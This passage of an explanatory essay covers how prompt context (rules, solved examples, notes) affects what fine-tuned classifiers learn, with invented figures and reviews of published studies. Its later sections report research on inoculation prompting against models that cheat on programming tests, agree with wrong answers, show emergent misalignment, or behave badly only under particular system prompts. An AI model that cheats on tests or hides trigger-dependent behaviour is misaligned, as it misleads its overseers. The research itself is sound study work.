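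Zhu and colleagues also tested which rules the model stores. They chose some rules from one phrasebook and made sure that no training string needed them, though the model still read them thousands of times in its prompts. The model later failed on strings that needed those rules, and the result was the same for each of the five phrasebooks. The model had stored only rules whose absence raised its training loss.

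### Why a partial rule book helps

Making the task harder doesn't by itself explain why dropout beats training with no rules at all. Zhu and colleagues studied this in a simplified mathematical model in which each translation step has its own table of weights. If one rule is missing and the others are in the prompt, every other step is correct, so the error comes from the missing rule and the gradient for that rule points strongly towards the correct replacement. When many rules are missing, an error in the output could have come from any of them.

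They measured this by counting how often the largest gradient entry for a rule missing from the first phrasebook was the correct one. This share fell as they left out more rules, and fell further when they spread the omissions over several phrasebooks. Larger batches of examples helped but could not make up for high rates of omission.

In the same simplified model, they proved that the number of examples needed without context grows exponentially with the number of translation steps. With rules dropped one at a time, a search procedure needs a number that grows only a little faster than the number of steps. Their proof for gradient descent covers two steps, and they leave larger numbers as a conjecture supported by simulations. The experiments on Llama used five steps throughout, so they show a tenfold saving and do not test the exponential growth. (The paper's discussion also calls the task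 too difficult for this model to learn by plain fine-tuning, which sits awkwardly with a tenfold saving over plain fine-tuning.)

The preparation is a large requirement that is easy to overlook. When Zhu and colleagues skipped it and started from the ordinary Llama model, annealed dropout did not work. The model has to be able to use the context before the context can help it learn. Pre-training may already provide this ability for tasks described in ordinary language, but Zhu and colleagues did not test such tasks and leave real math and coding problems to future work.

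### Asking for the trait nobody wants

If a model learns less from an answer that its prompt already predicts, developers can use this on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they fine-tune a model on answers with an unwanted trait and add an instruction to show that trait to the training prompts. When they later use the model without the instruction, it shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

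In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a classifier and other models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4 and all others 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the false cue easy to find. The test reviews reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

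The inoculated models were trained with an extra sentence in their prompts, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." When tested without the sentence, they were much more accurate than models trained without it, and the best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue. Sentences about the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. The prompt already linked ambiance to high ratings, so the models did not have to learn that link from the labels.

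Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each sentence made the model rely on the cue before any fine-tuning. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculation. The equivalent correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings: cheating on programming tests, agreeing with a user's wrong answer and writing abusive replies. The method of choosing prompts failed for one model without instruction training because none of the prompts made it cheat before fine-tuning, although some still protected it.

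The name "inoculation prompting" came from Daniel Tan, whose group was testing the same idea at the same time. In one experiment, Tan's group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. They varied the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and then tested each model with a prompt that mentioned neither trait and asked it to be concise. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed one trait without the other:

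| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2 | 0 |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75 | 0 |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0 | 96 |

No training answer was in English or ordinary Spanish. In each case the model had mostly learned the trait the prompt did not ask for. The effect of the Spanish prompt was less stable than it appears in the table. When the test prompt no longer asked the model to be concise, the figure for the Spanish prompt fell from 75 per cent to 35, while the figure for the capitals prompt rose from 96 to 100.

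### The gap that the prompt leaves

An appendix by Wichers and colleagues turns this into a formula. Let T₀ be how strongly the original model shows a trait with an ordinary prompt, and Tₛ how strongly it shows it with the special training prompt. Let T* be the level in the training answers. If training succeeds completely, it closes the gap between Tₛ and T*. The model tested with an ordinary prompt then ends up at

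T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

where k is the share of the change that carries over when the special prompt is gone. If the prompt alone already brings the model to the target, the gap is zero and training leaves the ordinary behaviour where it was.

The formula also applies to traits that developers want, such as giving the right label. The employee's note then acts as an accidental inoculation against learning to judge urgency. The formula also separates two ways that training with context can fail. The gap may be too small for the model to learn much, or k may be low because what the model learned works only with the training prompt.

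To test how stable k is, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two chosen traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and measured eight traits before and after. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1 and somewhat lower where the change was large. These were traits of style, so k may be quite different for a classifier whose notes reveal the answer.

In the same experiments, a prompt asking for playful answers was meant to stop the model from learning playfulness while it learned empathy. The prompt blocked both, because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. A prompt can therefore prevent a model from learning traits that the prompt doesn't mention.

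Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. Before training, they measured the loss on answers written in an "evil" persona. The average loss per token was 3.703 with no special prompt, 3.358 with prompts that asked for evil answers, and 3.831 with neutral prompts. After fine-tuning, models trained with the evil prompts scored about 32 out of 100 for evil, compared with about 92 for models trained with no special prompt. Neutral prompts gave almost no protection.

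The loss falls by only 9 per cent, but that average includes every word of a long answer, and most of the words have little to do with being evil. When a classifier is trained on one token, the loss covers only that token, so if the prompt predicts it, there is nothing else in the loss left to predict.

Grant and colleagues also looked at the part of the gradient that pushes the model's internal state towards the evil persona. The evil prompts brought it close to zero, as expected from the argument. But when the researchers deleted this part of the gradient throughout training, with no special prompt, the model became almost as evil as it did without the deletion (89.6 instead of 90.0). A weaker push in that direction therefore cannot fully explain the effect, part of which may come from testing with a different prompt from the one used in training.

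A model can still learn something from a smaller update. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour under other system prompts, including harmless ones. Inoculation can also fail. The LessWrong post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes trying several simple prompts on a dataset of realistic cheating, none of which produced a clean reduction.

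### Leaving the context out at random

The terminal company could keep the notes in its training prompts and leave each one out with a probability of 20 per cent. With the invented figures from the start of the section, the average error signal at the beginning of training would be

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096

This signal is nearly five times as large as when the note is always present, and more than four fifths of it comes from the prompts without a note. But it is only about a quarter of the 0.40 the company would get by deleting every note.

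Zhu and colleagues' model gained from dropout because the remaining rules made the missing one easier to find. The employee's note doesn't help in this way, because it reveals the label, and removing it just leaves ordinary training on messages. If the company keeps the note in four out of five prompts, the model learns little from those four labels. Since new messages arrive without notes, the company should delete all the notes from the training prompts.

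A rubric with several conditions can still predict many labels when one condition is missing. Suppose it defines an urgent message as one from a customer who cannot take payments and whose shop is open. If some prompts omit the second condition, the first is still enough to classify many messages correctly, and the remaining errors come mostly from shops that are closed. In principle, the model could then learn the missing condition quickly from the labels. There is little reason to train it this way if the rubric will always be in the prompt, but it could help a company that wants to save the cost of processing a long rubric with every message. Few-shot examples may show the model how to judge a message or simply give it a label to copy.

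Context speeds learning when it supplies part of the method, the model already knows how to use it, and training regularly exposes what is missing from the weights. It replaces learning when it is always present and is enough to produce the answer. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the same phrasebooks had both effects, depending only on whether some rules were missing.

Changing the prompt on a small share of training examples can change the outcome. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared ways of assigning prompts to the same training answers, 5 per cent of which were clean examples. When the clean examples had an ordinary prompt instead of the inoculation prompt, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one, on average across six set-ups. In one set-up, on poetic style, the unwanted trait became more common.

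The company can also use the notes without putting them in the training prompts. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes context distillation, in which a model is trained without some context to reproduce the output it would have given with that context. For the message about failed payments, the model would answer 0.98 with the note and 0.60 without it, so the error signal would be 0.38 in size. The staff's own label gives 0.40, so distillation adds nothing for messages that already have labels. But for old messages that have a note and no label, it turns the note into an approximate label. This use of the notes is acceptable if they are accurate enough, even though including them in the prompt would be leakage.

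If the company later puts the notes back into such a model's prompt, the model's answers may get worse. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that restoring the context after distillation can make a model get questions wrong that it answers correctly without the context.

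## Removing the examples in training, at test, or both

The terminal company can remove its six solved examples at test or in training. To remove them at test, it keeps the classifier it has already trained and deletes the examples only from its evaluation prompts. This measures how much that classifier depends on the examples. To remove them in training, it trains a fresh copy of the original model on the same labelled messages, with no examples in the prompts. This measures what the model can learn from the labels alone. The two results can support opposite conclusions, so the company has to do both.

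### Six accuracies

Suppose the company tests on 1,000 new messages, half of them urgent, so that guessing gets 50 per cent right. For now it deletes the employees' notes from every prompt, so that only the examples vary. It trains one copy of the model with the examples and one without. It then tests both copies and the untrained model with each kind of prompt, and gets these percentages of correct answers (the figures are invented):

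| | Examples at test | No examples at test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 70 |
| Trained with examples | 91 | 72 |
| Trained without examples | 89 | 90 |

Differences within a column come from training, because the test prompt stays the same. The model is the same across each row, so differences there come from the examples in the test prompt.

The comparison that isolates the labels is 90 against 70. Neither of those models had an example in its prompt at any point, so the 20 points come from training on messages and labels alone. (They may reflect a new rule or better use of something the model already knew, which these six figures cannot separate.)

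The copy trained with examples beats the untrained model by 13 points when both have the examples, and by only 2 when neither does. Its accuracy of 72 without examples has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to compare each message with the six examples and copy the label of the closest one, much like the lookup that Gao and Gao traced, and learned little about urgency from the labels. Or it may have learned the company's rule but apply it only when the prompt looks like its training prompts. The score of 90 comes from a different copy of the model, so it shows that these labels are enough to teach the task, but not that the copy trained with examples learned it from them. To distinguish the two explanations, the company would need a further test with placebo context, which keeps the form of the examples but not their information.

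In the bottom row, examples make no difference to the copy trained without them, though they helped the untrained model by 8 points. The trained copy may already have learned what the examples would have added, or training may have weakened its ability to use examples. Malu and colleagues found signs of such weakening in translation. When the prompt contained an example very close to the sentence to translate, models fine-tuned without examples did worse than the same models before fine-tuning.

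Running only half of the test can lead to serious mistakes. Someone who only deletes the examples from the finished classifier's prompt sees accuracy fall from 91 to 72 and may conclude that the labels are useless. Someone who only compares the two copies, each with the prompt it was trained on, sees 91 and 90 and may decide that the examples are unnecessary. That is true only of the copy trained without them. If the company deletes the examples from the other copy's prompt, perhaps because that copy is already in use, accuracy drops to 72.

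### If the last figure were 73

If the 90 were 73 and the other five figures stayed the same, training on labels without examples would gain only 3 points over the untrained model, which could be chance with 1,000 messages. The company could no longer drop the examples, since every score near 90 would have them in the test prompt. It would also be harder to attribute the 72 to the change in prompt. That explanation was plausible when labels alone had taught another copy to score 90, because the copy trained with examples could have learned the rule too. With 73, there would no longer be any evidence that these labels can teach the model to classify messages without examples.

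Even then, it would be wrong to report that the model learned nothing from the labels, because the copy trained without examples scores 89 when it gets them at test, 11 points more than the untrained model with the same prompt. In practice that score would probably fall too, to somewhere near 78. If it didn't, the model would have learned something from the labels that helps only when the examples are in the prompt.

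### Keeping everything else the same

The comparisons are valid only if nothing but the examples changes, and small details of a prompt can matter nearly as much as training. In *Fine-Tuning Llama 3 for Sentence Classification*, McCormick trained a model to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with two fixed examples in the prompt and the loss computed only on the label word. The score was a correlation between answers and labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Training raised it by 0.092, from 0.555 to 0.647. Putting quotation marks around the two label words in the prompt had raised the trained model's score by 0.076. Like many practical guides, the tutorial covers only two of the six cells, the untrained and the trained model with examples. It didn't train a version without examples, so its results can't establish whether the examples were necessary.

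If different models get different examples, a lucky choice for one of them can look like an effect of training. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) describes a good procedure for the untrained baseline. For each test item, a random seed derived from the item's identifier selects four solved examples, and the same four appear in every version of the prompt. They are other items from the same task's test data, with correct labels, which favours the untrained model. The untrained baseline still scored below the best training method on every model and measure. The terminal company uses the same six examples in every prompt, so it only has to keep them out of the training and test messages.

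Each copy of the model also needs its own training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. When Bornschein and colleagues chose settings separately for each of their 23 benchmark tasks, their nine-billion-parameter model scored 9.0 points higher with examples in its training and test prompts than with none. When they used one fixed setting per method for all tasks, the gap was 17.5 points, because unsuitable settings lowered scores far more when the model was fine-tuned without examples. A company that tunes its training settings for prompts with examples and then reuses them for prompts without examples could therefore make the examples seem much more useful than they are.

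### A second grid for the notes

The company should repeat the whole exercise for the employees' notes, since a classifier can depend on notes and not on examples, or the reverse. This time it leaves the examples out of every prompt (the figures are again invented):

| | Note at test | No note at test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88 | 70 |
| Trained with notes | 97 | 74 |
| Trained without notes | 92 | 90 |

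New messages arrive without notes, so only the right-hand column predicts how the classifier will do in use. In that column, training with notes gains 4 points and training without them gains 20. The company will never see the 97, the highest figure in either table, in practice. It could see the 91 from the first table, though, because it can put the same six examples in front of every new message.

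Removing one kind of context at a time can miss a problem if both kinds supply the answer. Suppose a classifier trained with examples and notes scores 97 when its test prompt has both, 96 with the notes alone, 80 with the examples alone and 71 with neither. Someone who removes only the examples sees a loss of one point and may think the model has learned the task, when it is relying on the notes.

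To cover every combination, the company would train four copies of the model (with examples and notes, with examples only, with notes only, and with neither), then test each copy and the untrained model with the same four kinds of prompt. This would give 20 accuracies from only four training runs, and testing a finished classifier on 1,000 short messages takes little compute.

### One point on 1,000 messages

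In the first table, the best score with examples was 91 and the best without was 90. Had the company used a different 1,000 messages, both figures would have come out a little differently. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 messages each, the 95 per cent margin on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1000) = 0.026

or 2.6 points. The examples' advantage is therefore 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.6. The 20 points between 90 and 70 have a margin of 3.4, so they are in no danger. The 2 points between 72 and 70 have a margin of 4.0.

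A difference of 1 ± 2.6 points is not statistically significant, but the interval includes a real advantage of 3 points, or 30 more correct answers in every 1,000. People often report such a result as "no difference", when the test may have been too small to detect one. With only 100 messages per score, even scores of 91 and 82 would not differ significantly.

The company can get a narrower margin at no cost, because it tested both copies on the *same* 1,000 messages. Most of them are easy, and both copies get them right. Only the messages on which exactly one copy is right can affect the difference. Let b be the number that only the copy with examples gets right, c the number that only the copy without them gets right, and n the total. The margin is then

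1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Accuracies of 91 and 90 mean that b is 10 larger than c. If b is 30 and c is 20, the margin is 1.4 points and the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4. If b is 12 and c is 2, the margin is 0.7 points, so the same one-point advantage is statistically significant. The company has to save each model's answer to every message because the two accuracies alone don't show how often the models disagreed.

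McNemar's test uses the same two counts. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. That probability is about 0.20 for 30 against 20 and about 0.01 for 12 against 2.

Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. The same model trained on the same messages in a different order makes somewhat different errors, so the company should repeat each training run with several random seeds. Suppose five pairs of runs give the examples advantages of 2.4, −1.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 1.6 points. Any one of these pairs alone could have suggested anything from a clear benefit to a slight harm. The average is again 1 point, but the interval, from −0.8 to 2.8, is wider than the paired interval from a single pair of runs.

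To conclude that the examples are unnecessary, the company needs to decide before seeing any results how large a drop in score it will accept. Otherwise it could always choose a limit that the results satisfy. Weighing the cost of processing the examples with every message against the harm from a missed emergency, it might accept a drop of less than 3 points. The paired interval ends at 2.4 and the interval from five seeds at 2.8, so both support dropping the examples, but the unpaired interval ends at 3.6 and does not.

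### Fine-tuning with and without examples

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020), published within months of GPT-3, fine-tuned smaller models on a handful of labelled items, with solved examples added to each prompt. Its methods beat standard fine-tuning by 11 per cent on average and by up to 30 points. That gain also includes the effect of automatically generated prompts, so it can't all be attributed to the examples.

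Six months later, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, instead fine-tuned models with "null prompts", which contain no examples and no description of the task. Their accuracy was competitive with that of models given carefully written prompts on a wide range of tasks, again with few labelled items. So labels can evidently produce much of the accuracy that people had credited to the prompt.

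Bornschein and colleagues give the broadest recent comparison. Their 23 tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for the best models in 2022. One task, for example, asks whether a list of walking directions leads back to the starting point. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model they trained, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, with 30 labelled items per task and with about 150:

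| | 30 items | About 150 items |
|---|---|---|
| Examples alone, no training | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned and tested without examples | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned and tested with examples | 72.3 | 81.8 |

Each experiment was run with five seeds, and the averages are accurate to within about 2 points, so the 9.2-point advantage of fine-tuning with examples is not noise. The labels also had an effect. With more labelled items, fine-tuning without examples improved by 10 points, while the untrained model did no better, even though its prompt could include up to 100 examples.

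It is less certain that the 9.2 points come from having examples in the prompt. The loss also covers the examples' labels, so a prompt with five examples trains the model on six labels, and the two kinds of fine-tuning differ in how many labels the model trains on as well as in the prompt. This difference may matter. The experiments used up to 15 passes through the data, and the best single setting across all tasks for fine-tuning without examples used all 15 at every model size, so more passes might have improved it further.

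Their results on 11 more ordinary language tasks, with 100 labelled items or fewer, are closer to what a company would see. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.6 per cent after fine-tuning without examples and 86.4 with them. But each task's score is based on only 50 predictions, so the average has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The 3.8-point gap is therefore much weaker evidence than the 9.2-point gap.

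Both fine-tuned versions were tested on prompts like those they were trained on, so these figures fill only the two matched cells of the grid. Bornschein and colleagues also varied the number of examples separately in training and at test on eight of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They found no consistent pattern, as the results differed widely between tasks and between training set sizes (their appendix C.3 shows a selection). With 100 test items per task, an accuracy near 80 per cent from a single run has a margin of error of about 8 points, which could easily have hidden a modest pattern. When they used the same number of examples in training and at test, most of the gain came from the first example, and there was little or none after about five.

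### When labels are plentiful

In sequence labelling, a model marks the parts of a sentence that belong to certain classes, such as the names of people and places. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, fine-tuned five models on four sequence labelling tasks with 0, 1, 5 or 10 examples in the prompt, and averaged four runs of each. Fine-tuned on about 14,000 sentences to recognise names, Gemma 7B reached an F1 score of 93.2 with no examples and between 93.4 and 93.8 with them, a gain of at most 0.6 points. Without fine-tuning, a version of the same model scored 24.5 with no examples and 67.7 with ten, a gain of about 43 points.

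(The untrained scores come from the instruction-trained version of Gemma, and the fine-tuned scores from the base version. The gain from training is thus not an exact before-and-after figure, though a gap of this size leaves little doubt about the direction.)

The examples sometimes helped more when there were fewer labels. On a task with 670 training sentences, Mistral 7B's score rose from 32.7 without examples to 37.7 with ten. On the task with the most classes, ten examples lowered Llama 2's score from 81.7 to 55.6. Dukić and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the prompt, since 27 classes already require a long instruction.

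They also trained with the loss either on the final answer alone or on the examples' answers too, which separates the effect of the examples as context from the effect of their labels in the loss. Bornschein and colleagues did not separate the two. On requests to banks and hotels, Llama 3 scored 72.2 after fine-tuning without examples. With ten examples, it scored 68.9 when the loss covered only the final answer and 72.6 when it covered all of them. In this case the examples hurt as context, and the extra labels in the loss made up for the harm. The terminal company computes its loss on one token, so the 68.9 is the closer comparison.

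Dukić and colleagues always tested with as many examples as they had used in training, because this gave the best results on their validation data. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), a thesis on the same method, mentions the alternative of testing every model without examples but rejects it because the mismatch made results worse. The 72 in the company's table comes from this mismatch, training with examples and testing without them. A bad result there is a reason to change the test prompt if the goal is the best possible score, but it is also half of the evidence about whether the model needs its examples. Papers focused on high scores rarely report it.

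### A gain from examples on top of a gain from labels

If a classifier does much better with examples than without, it is tempting to say that the examples did the work and the labels taught nothing. The mistake is to read across a row of the grid when the question is about a column. A study of emotion recognition has four of the six cells, and both effects are large in it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Examples Matter*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to name the emotion in each line of a conversation. For every line, a search program picked the five most similar lines from other conversations in the training data and put them in the prompt with their labels. The scores are F1 averages, weighted by how common each emotion is:

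| | Acted dialogues (IEMOCAP) | Scenes from *Friends* (MELD) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 36.50 | 20.87 |
| Untrained, with examples | 11.12 | 7.57 |
| Trained and tested without examples | 71.74 | 69.54 |
| Trained and tested with examples | 92.65 | 78.71 |

On the scenes from *Friends*, fine-tuning on labels alone added 49 points, and including examples added another 9. These figures support the claim that examples help further, but Ma and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning alone cannot adequately teach the task is too strong given the 49-point gain.

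The examples made the untrained model much worse, scoring below what random guessing among six or seven emotions would typically get. This is probably because its answers were in the wrong form, for instance words that were not on the list of emotions. An untrained baseline should not depend on answer format. If the company compares only the probabilities of "1" and "0", every model gives a valid answer to every message.

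The choice of examples mattered on *Friends* but hardly at all on the acted dialogues. With five random examples instead of similar ones, the score on *Friends* was 69.24, no better than with no examples. The benefit there therefore came from the content of the similar lines, and their labels may have been good guesses at the answer. On the acted dialogues, random examples gave 92.25, almost as high as similar ones. It is hard to see why unrelated lines would raise a trained model's score by 20 points, and I would want leakage ruled out before relying on that figure. The test set is also effectively small, because its 1,622 lines come from only 31 conversations.

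"With examples" can thus describe quite different prompts, and an average over all test items can hide the differences between them. Malu and colleagues therefore grouped their test items by how closely the best example in the prompt matched them. Models trained with random examples scored about the same however close the match was. In most settings, models trained with similar examples did well when a close match was available and poorly when it was not. If the terminal company replaces its six fixed examples with ones retrieved from its archive, it should fill in the grid separately for messages with and without a close match.

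Examples can also be useful when labels alone are sufficient, because they reduce the number of labels a model needs. Bornschein and colleagues trained models to read strings of 20 zeros and ones and state "even" or "odd" at each digit. With examples in the prompt but no training, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma barely reached 2 per cent, even with 300 examples. Fine-tuning without examples reached 100 per cent with about 100 labelled strings, while fine-tuning with examples needed only about 30. Testing only at 30 strings would have shown a clear advantage for examples, but not that labels alone are sufficient when there are more of them.

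### Another classifier's answer as a note

The most complete published grid for a note comes from sentiment analysis. Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 102,000 reviews to label them negative, neutral or positive. In some prompts, a note gave the label proposed by ELECTRA, a much smaller model that Beno had fine-tuned on the same reviews. The figures are averages of the F1 scores for the three classes, on 6,530 test reviews:

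| | Note at test | No note at test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.50 | 79.41 |
| Trained with notes | 81.84 | not reported |
| Trained without notes | 81.06 | 86.70 |

The note raised the untrained model's score by 3 points, a gain well beyond chance in a McNemar test on the first of two runs. The note lowered the score of the model trained without notes by almost 6 points. Part of that drop may have occurred because its training prompts had no notes. But the model trained with notes had been trained on such prompts 102,000 times, and it scored no higher than the untrained model with the same note.

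ELECTRA scored 79.14 on its own. GPT-4o-mini trained with notes had learned mostly to copy it, giving the same answer for 96 per cent of the test reviews. After five passes through the data instead of one, agreement fell to 90 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 83.67, still 3 points below the model trained for one pass without notes. Beno suggests that fine-tuning may bypass the critical thinking that lets the original model judge ELECTRA's answers.

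I think a simpler explanation is that the notes were more reliable in training than at test. ELECTRA had been trained on the same reviews as GPT-4o-mini, so its labels for them were probably right more often than its labels for new reviews. The losses fit this explanation. When GPT-4o-mini was trained with notes, its loss rose from 0.129 on the training reviews to 0.143 on the validation reviews, whereas without notes it fell from 0.138 to 0.111. The notes at test met the standard for legitimate context, but the notes in training did not, because they came from a model that had seen the answers.

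The missing cell would show how much GPT-4o-mini learned from the reviews themselves when it was trained with ELECTRA's answers in its prompt. Filling it in would only require testing an existing model again. A second weakness is that all the fine-tuning jobs used the same random seed. The second run repeated only the tests, so the small differences between runs are weak evidence of what a newly trained model would score.

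To use notes from a helper model, the terminal company could divide its labelled messages into five parts and train five helpers, each on four of the parts. Each training message would then get its note from the helper that had not trained on it, so the notes in training would be about as reliable as those on new messages.

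## When accuracy falls because the prompt is unfamiliar

The terminal company trained one classifier with six solved examples in every prompt. It scored 91 per cent with the examples and 72 per cent without them. The drop could mean that the classifier was taking its answers from the examples, but it may instead have learned the company's rule and apply it only after a familiar prompt. In training, the message never came straight after the instruction, so deleting the examples made the prompt unfamiliar as well as removing information.

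Rewording a prompt can change accuracy even when it removes no information. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) give an example of two prompts that ask the same question and differ by one word. Accuracy across the dataset was 86.27 per cent with one and 66.93 with the other, a gap about as large as the company's. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on reasoning and reading tasks with hand-written prompts, then tested it with other prompts. Its accuracy averaged 81.9 per cent, up from 61.2 before fine-tuning, so much of what it had learned carried over to the new prompts. But accuracy still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 8 points on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

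### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem earlier, when they tested whether certain pixels mattered by blanking them out and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a half-blank photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so accuracy might fall even if the missing pixels were useless. Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), also blanks out pixels in the training images and trains new classifiers on the modified images.

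In one experiment, researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of each image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a uniform colour. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new classifiers trained on the damaged images reached 63.53 per cent. Lost information can therefore account for at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original classifier lost.

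When the terminal company deletes the examples at test time, the result also reflects both how much the classifier relied on them and how badly it handles a prompt without them. Deleting them in training tests only whether a model needs the information they contain, and the copy that scored 90 did not need it.

Retraining produces a different model, though, and that model may reach the answer in a different way. Hooker and colleagues, for example, ran a test on artificial data in which each item consisted of 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the other 12 first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the deletions reached the four informative numbers. The original model probably did depend on the 12 uninformative numbers, although Hooker and colleagues present the result as a failure of testing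 without retraining. All 16 numbers contained the same random noise in different amounts, so a model could use the uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the informative ones. A retrained model could cancel the noise using whichever numbers remained.

Similarly, the company's first copy may look up every answer in the examples, while the second may have learned the rule only because it had nothing to look up. An unchanged score after retraining can also mean that other text, such as the employees' notes, supplied the same information.

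(*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores. That criticism concerns the method's original use, which was to rank techniques for finding important pixels. It matters less when someone deletes whole blocks of text.)

### Behaviour that stays with the training prompt

The best evidence that fine-tuned models can learn something and show it only after a familiar prompt comes from work on inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers add an instruction to the training prompts and leave it out later. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, replicated and extended seven set-ups from two papers on the technique. They call a behaviour conditional if the fine-tuned model shows it much more strongly with some pattern from its training prompts than with varied prompts that lack the pattern.

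Their most useful addition was a set of training runs with a fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They checked that these prompts did not bring out the traits before training. The prompt therefore doesn't help the model produce the training answers, so the model should have about as much to learn as it would without the prompt. If the trait is still weaker when the prompt is removed, the model probably learned to show the trait when that prompt is present.

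This happened in most of the set-ups, to very different degrees. The effect was strong in models trained on pairs of styles, such as French and playful, which lost both styles when tested with nothing in front of the user's message. It was moderate in four other set-ups, which involved bad medical advice, insecure code, cheating on tasks and persuasive forum replies. In the medical and code set-ups, only one of the irrelevant prompts had a clear effect. The set-up with programming tests was inconclusive.

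The exception was the set-up in which models learned to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Irrelevant training prompts did not suppress either trait. They made both traits more common in ordinary conversation, and on new problems of the kind used in training, both traits were close to their maximum whatever the prompt. A fixed prompt therefore does not always make behaviour conditional.

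Even a mismatch between two routine prompts can suppress behavior a model learned in training. Training a model on insecure code sometimes makes it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke found significantly less of it when they trained with the Qwen models' default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant." than when they used the second prompt for both. In the set-up with pairs of styles, the suppression also grew with the size of the training set, so a company cannot assume that more labels will solve the problem.

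*Don't Inoculate Everything* explains that if every training prompt contains the same sentence, the data doesn't show whether the learned behaviour should also appear without it. The terminal company's six fixed examples are also repeated text of this kind, but much longer.

Riché and Warncke then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. When the wanted trait was writing in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals, the fixed prompt had suppressed both almost completely. The rephrasings restored the French but left the capitals suppressed. In most other set-ups, they also brought back some of the unwanted trait. So part of inoculation's apparent success had come from the change of prompt between training and test. The size of that part is hard to estimate, because rephrasing may also weaken the inoculation itself.

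Each point in their charts comes from a single training run, so differences between individual irrelevant prompts may be due to chance. The models were also fairly weak. More importantly for the terminal company, the experiments measured traits of written answers, and a classifier's rule may behave differently. Martin and Roger's classifiers had the opposite fault, as they kept following their training when the prompt changed. Conditional behaviour could plausibly explain the fall from 91 to 72, but nobody yet knows how often it causes such falls.

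A similar effect occurs when the added context is a set of weights instead of text. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes training a model with a small set of extra, frozen weights that carry the unwanted trait, and compares them with two placebos. Random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as ordinary training. Weights that carried an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, possibly because the model had learned to show them only when those weights were present. Random noise may therefore be too weak a placebo, and the company would do better to fill the gap in its prompt with sensible text than with random characters.

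### Which prompts count as familiar

A placebo has to share the features of the training prompt that the model responds to, which may not be the ones a person would pick out. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation worked in nine of the copies, which almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt but nearly always did with the training prompt. They also did so at substantial rates after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. After "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never did it and others did it 90 per cent of the time, although only the random seed differed between them.

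The cue can also be the layout of the training data. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of ordinary chat and 20 per cent insecure code, with no special sentence added to the training prompts. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. A classifier could presumably attach its rule to the words "Message" and "Label" in the same way.

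*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar results with an invented token in the training prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still brought the behaviour back, but the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

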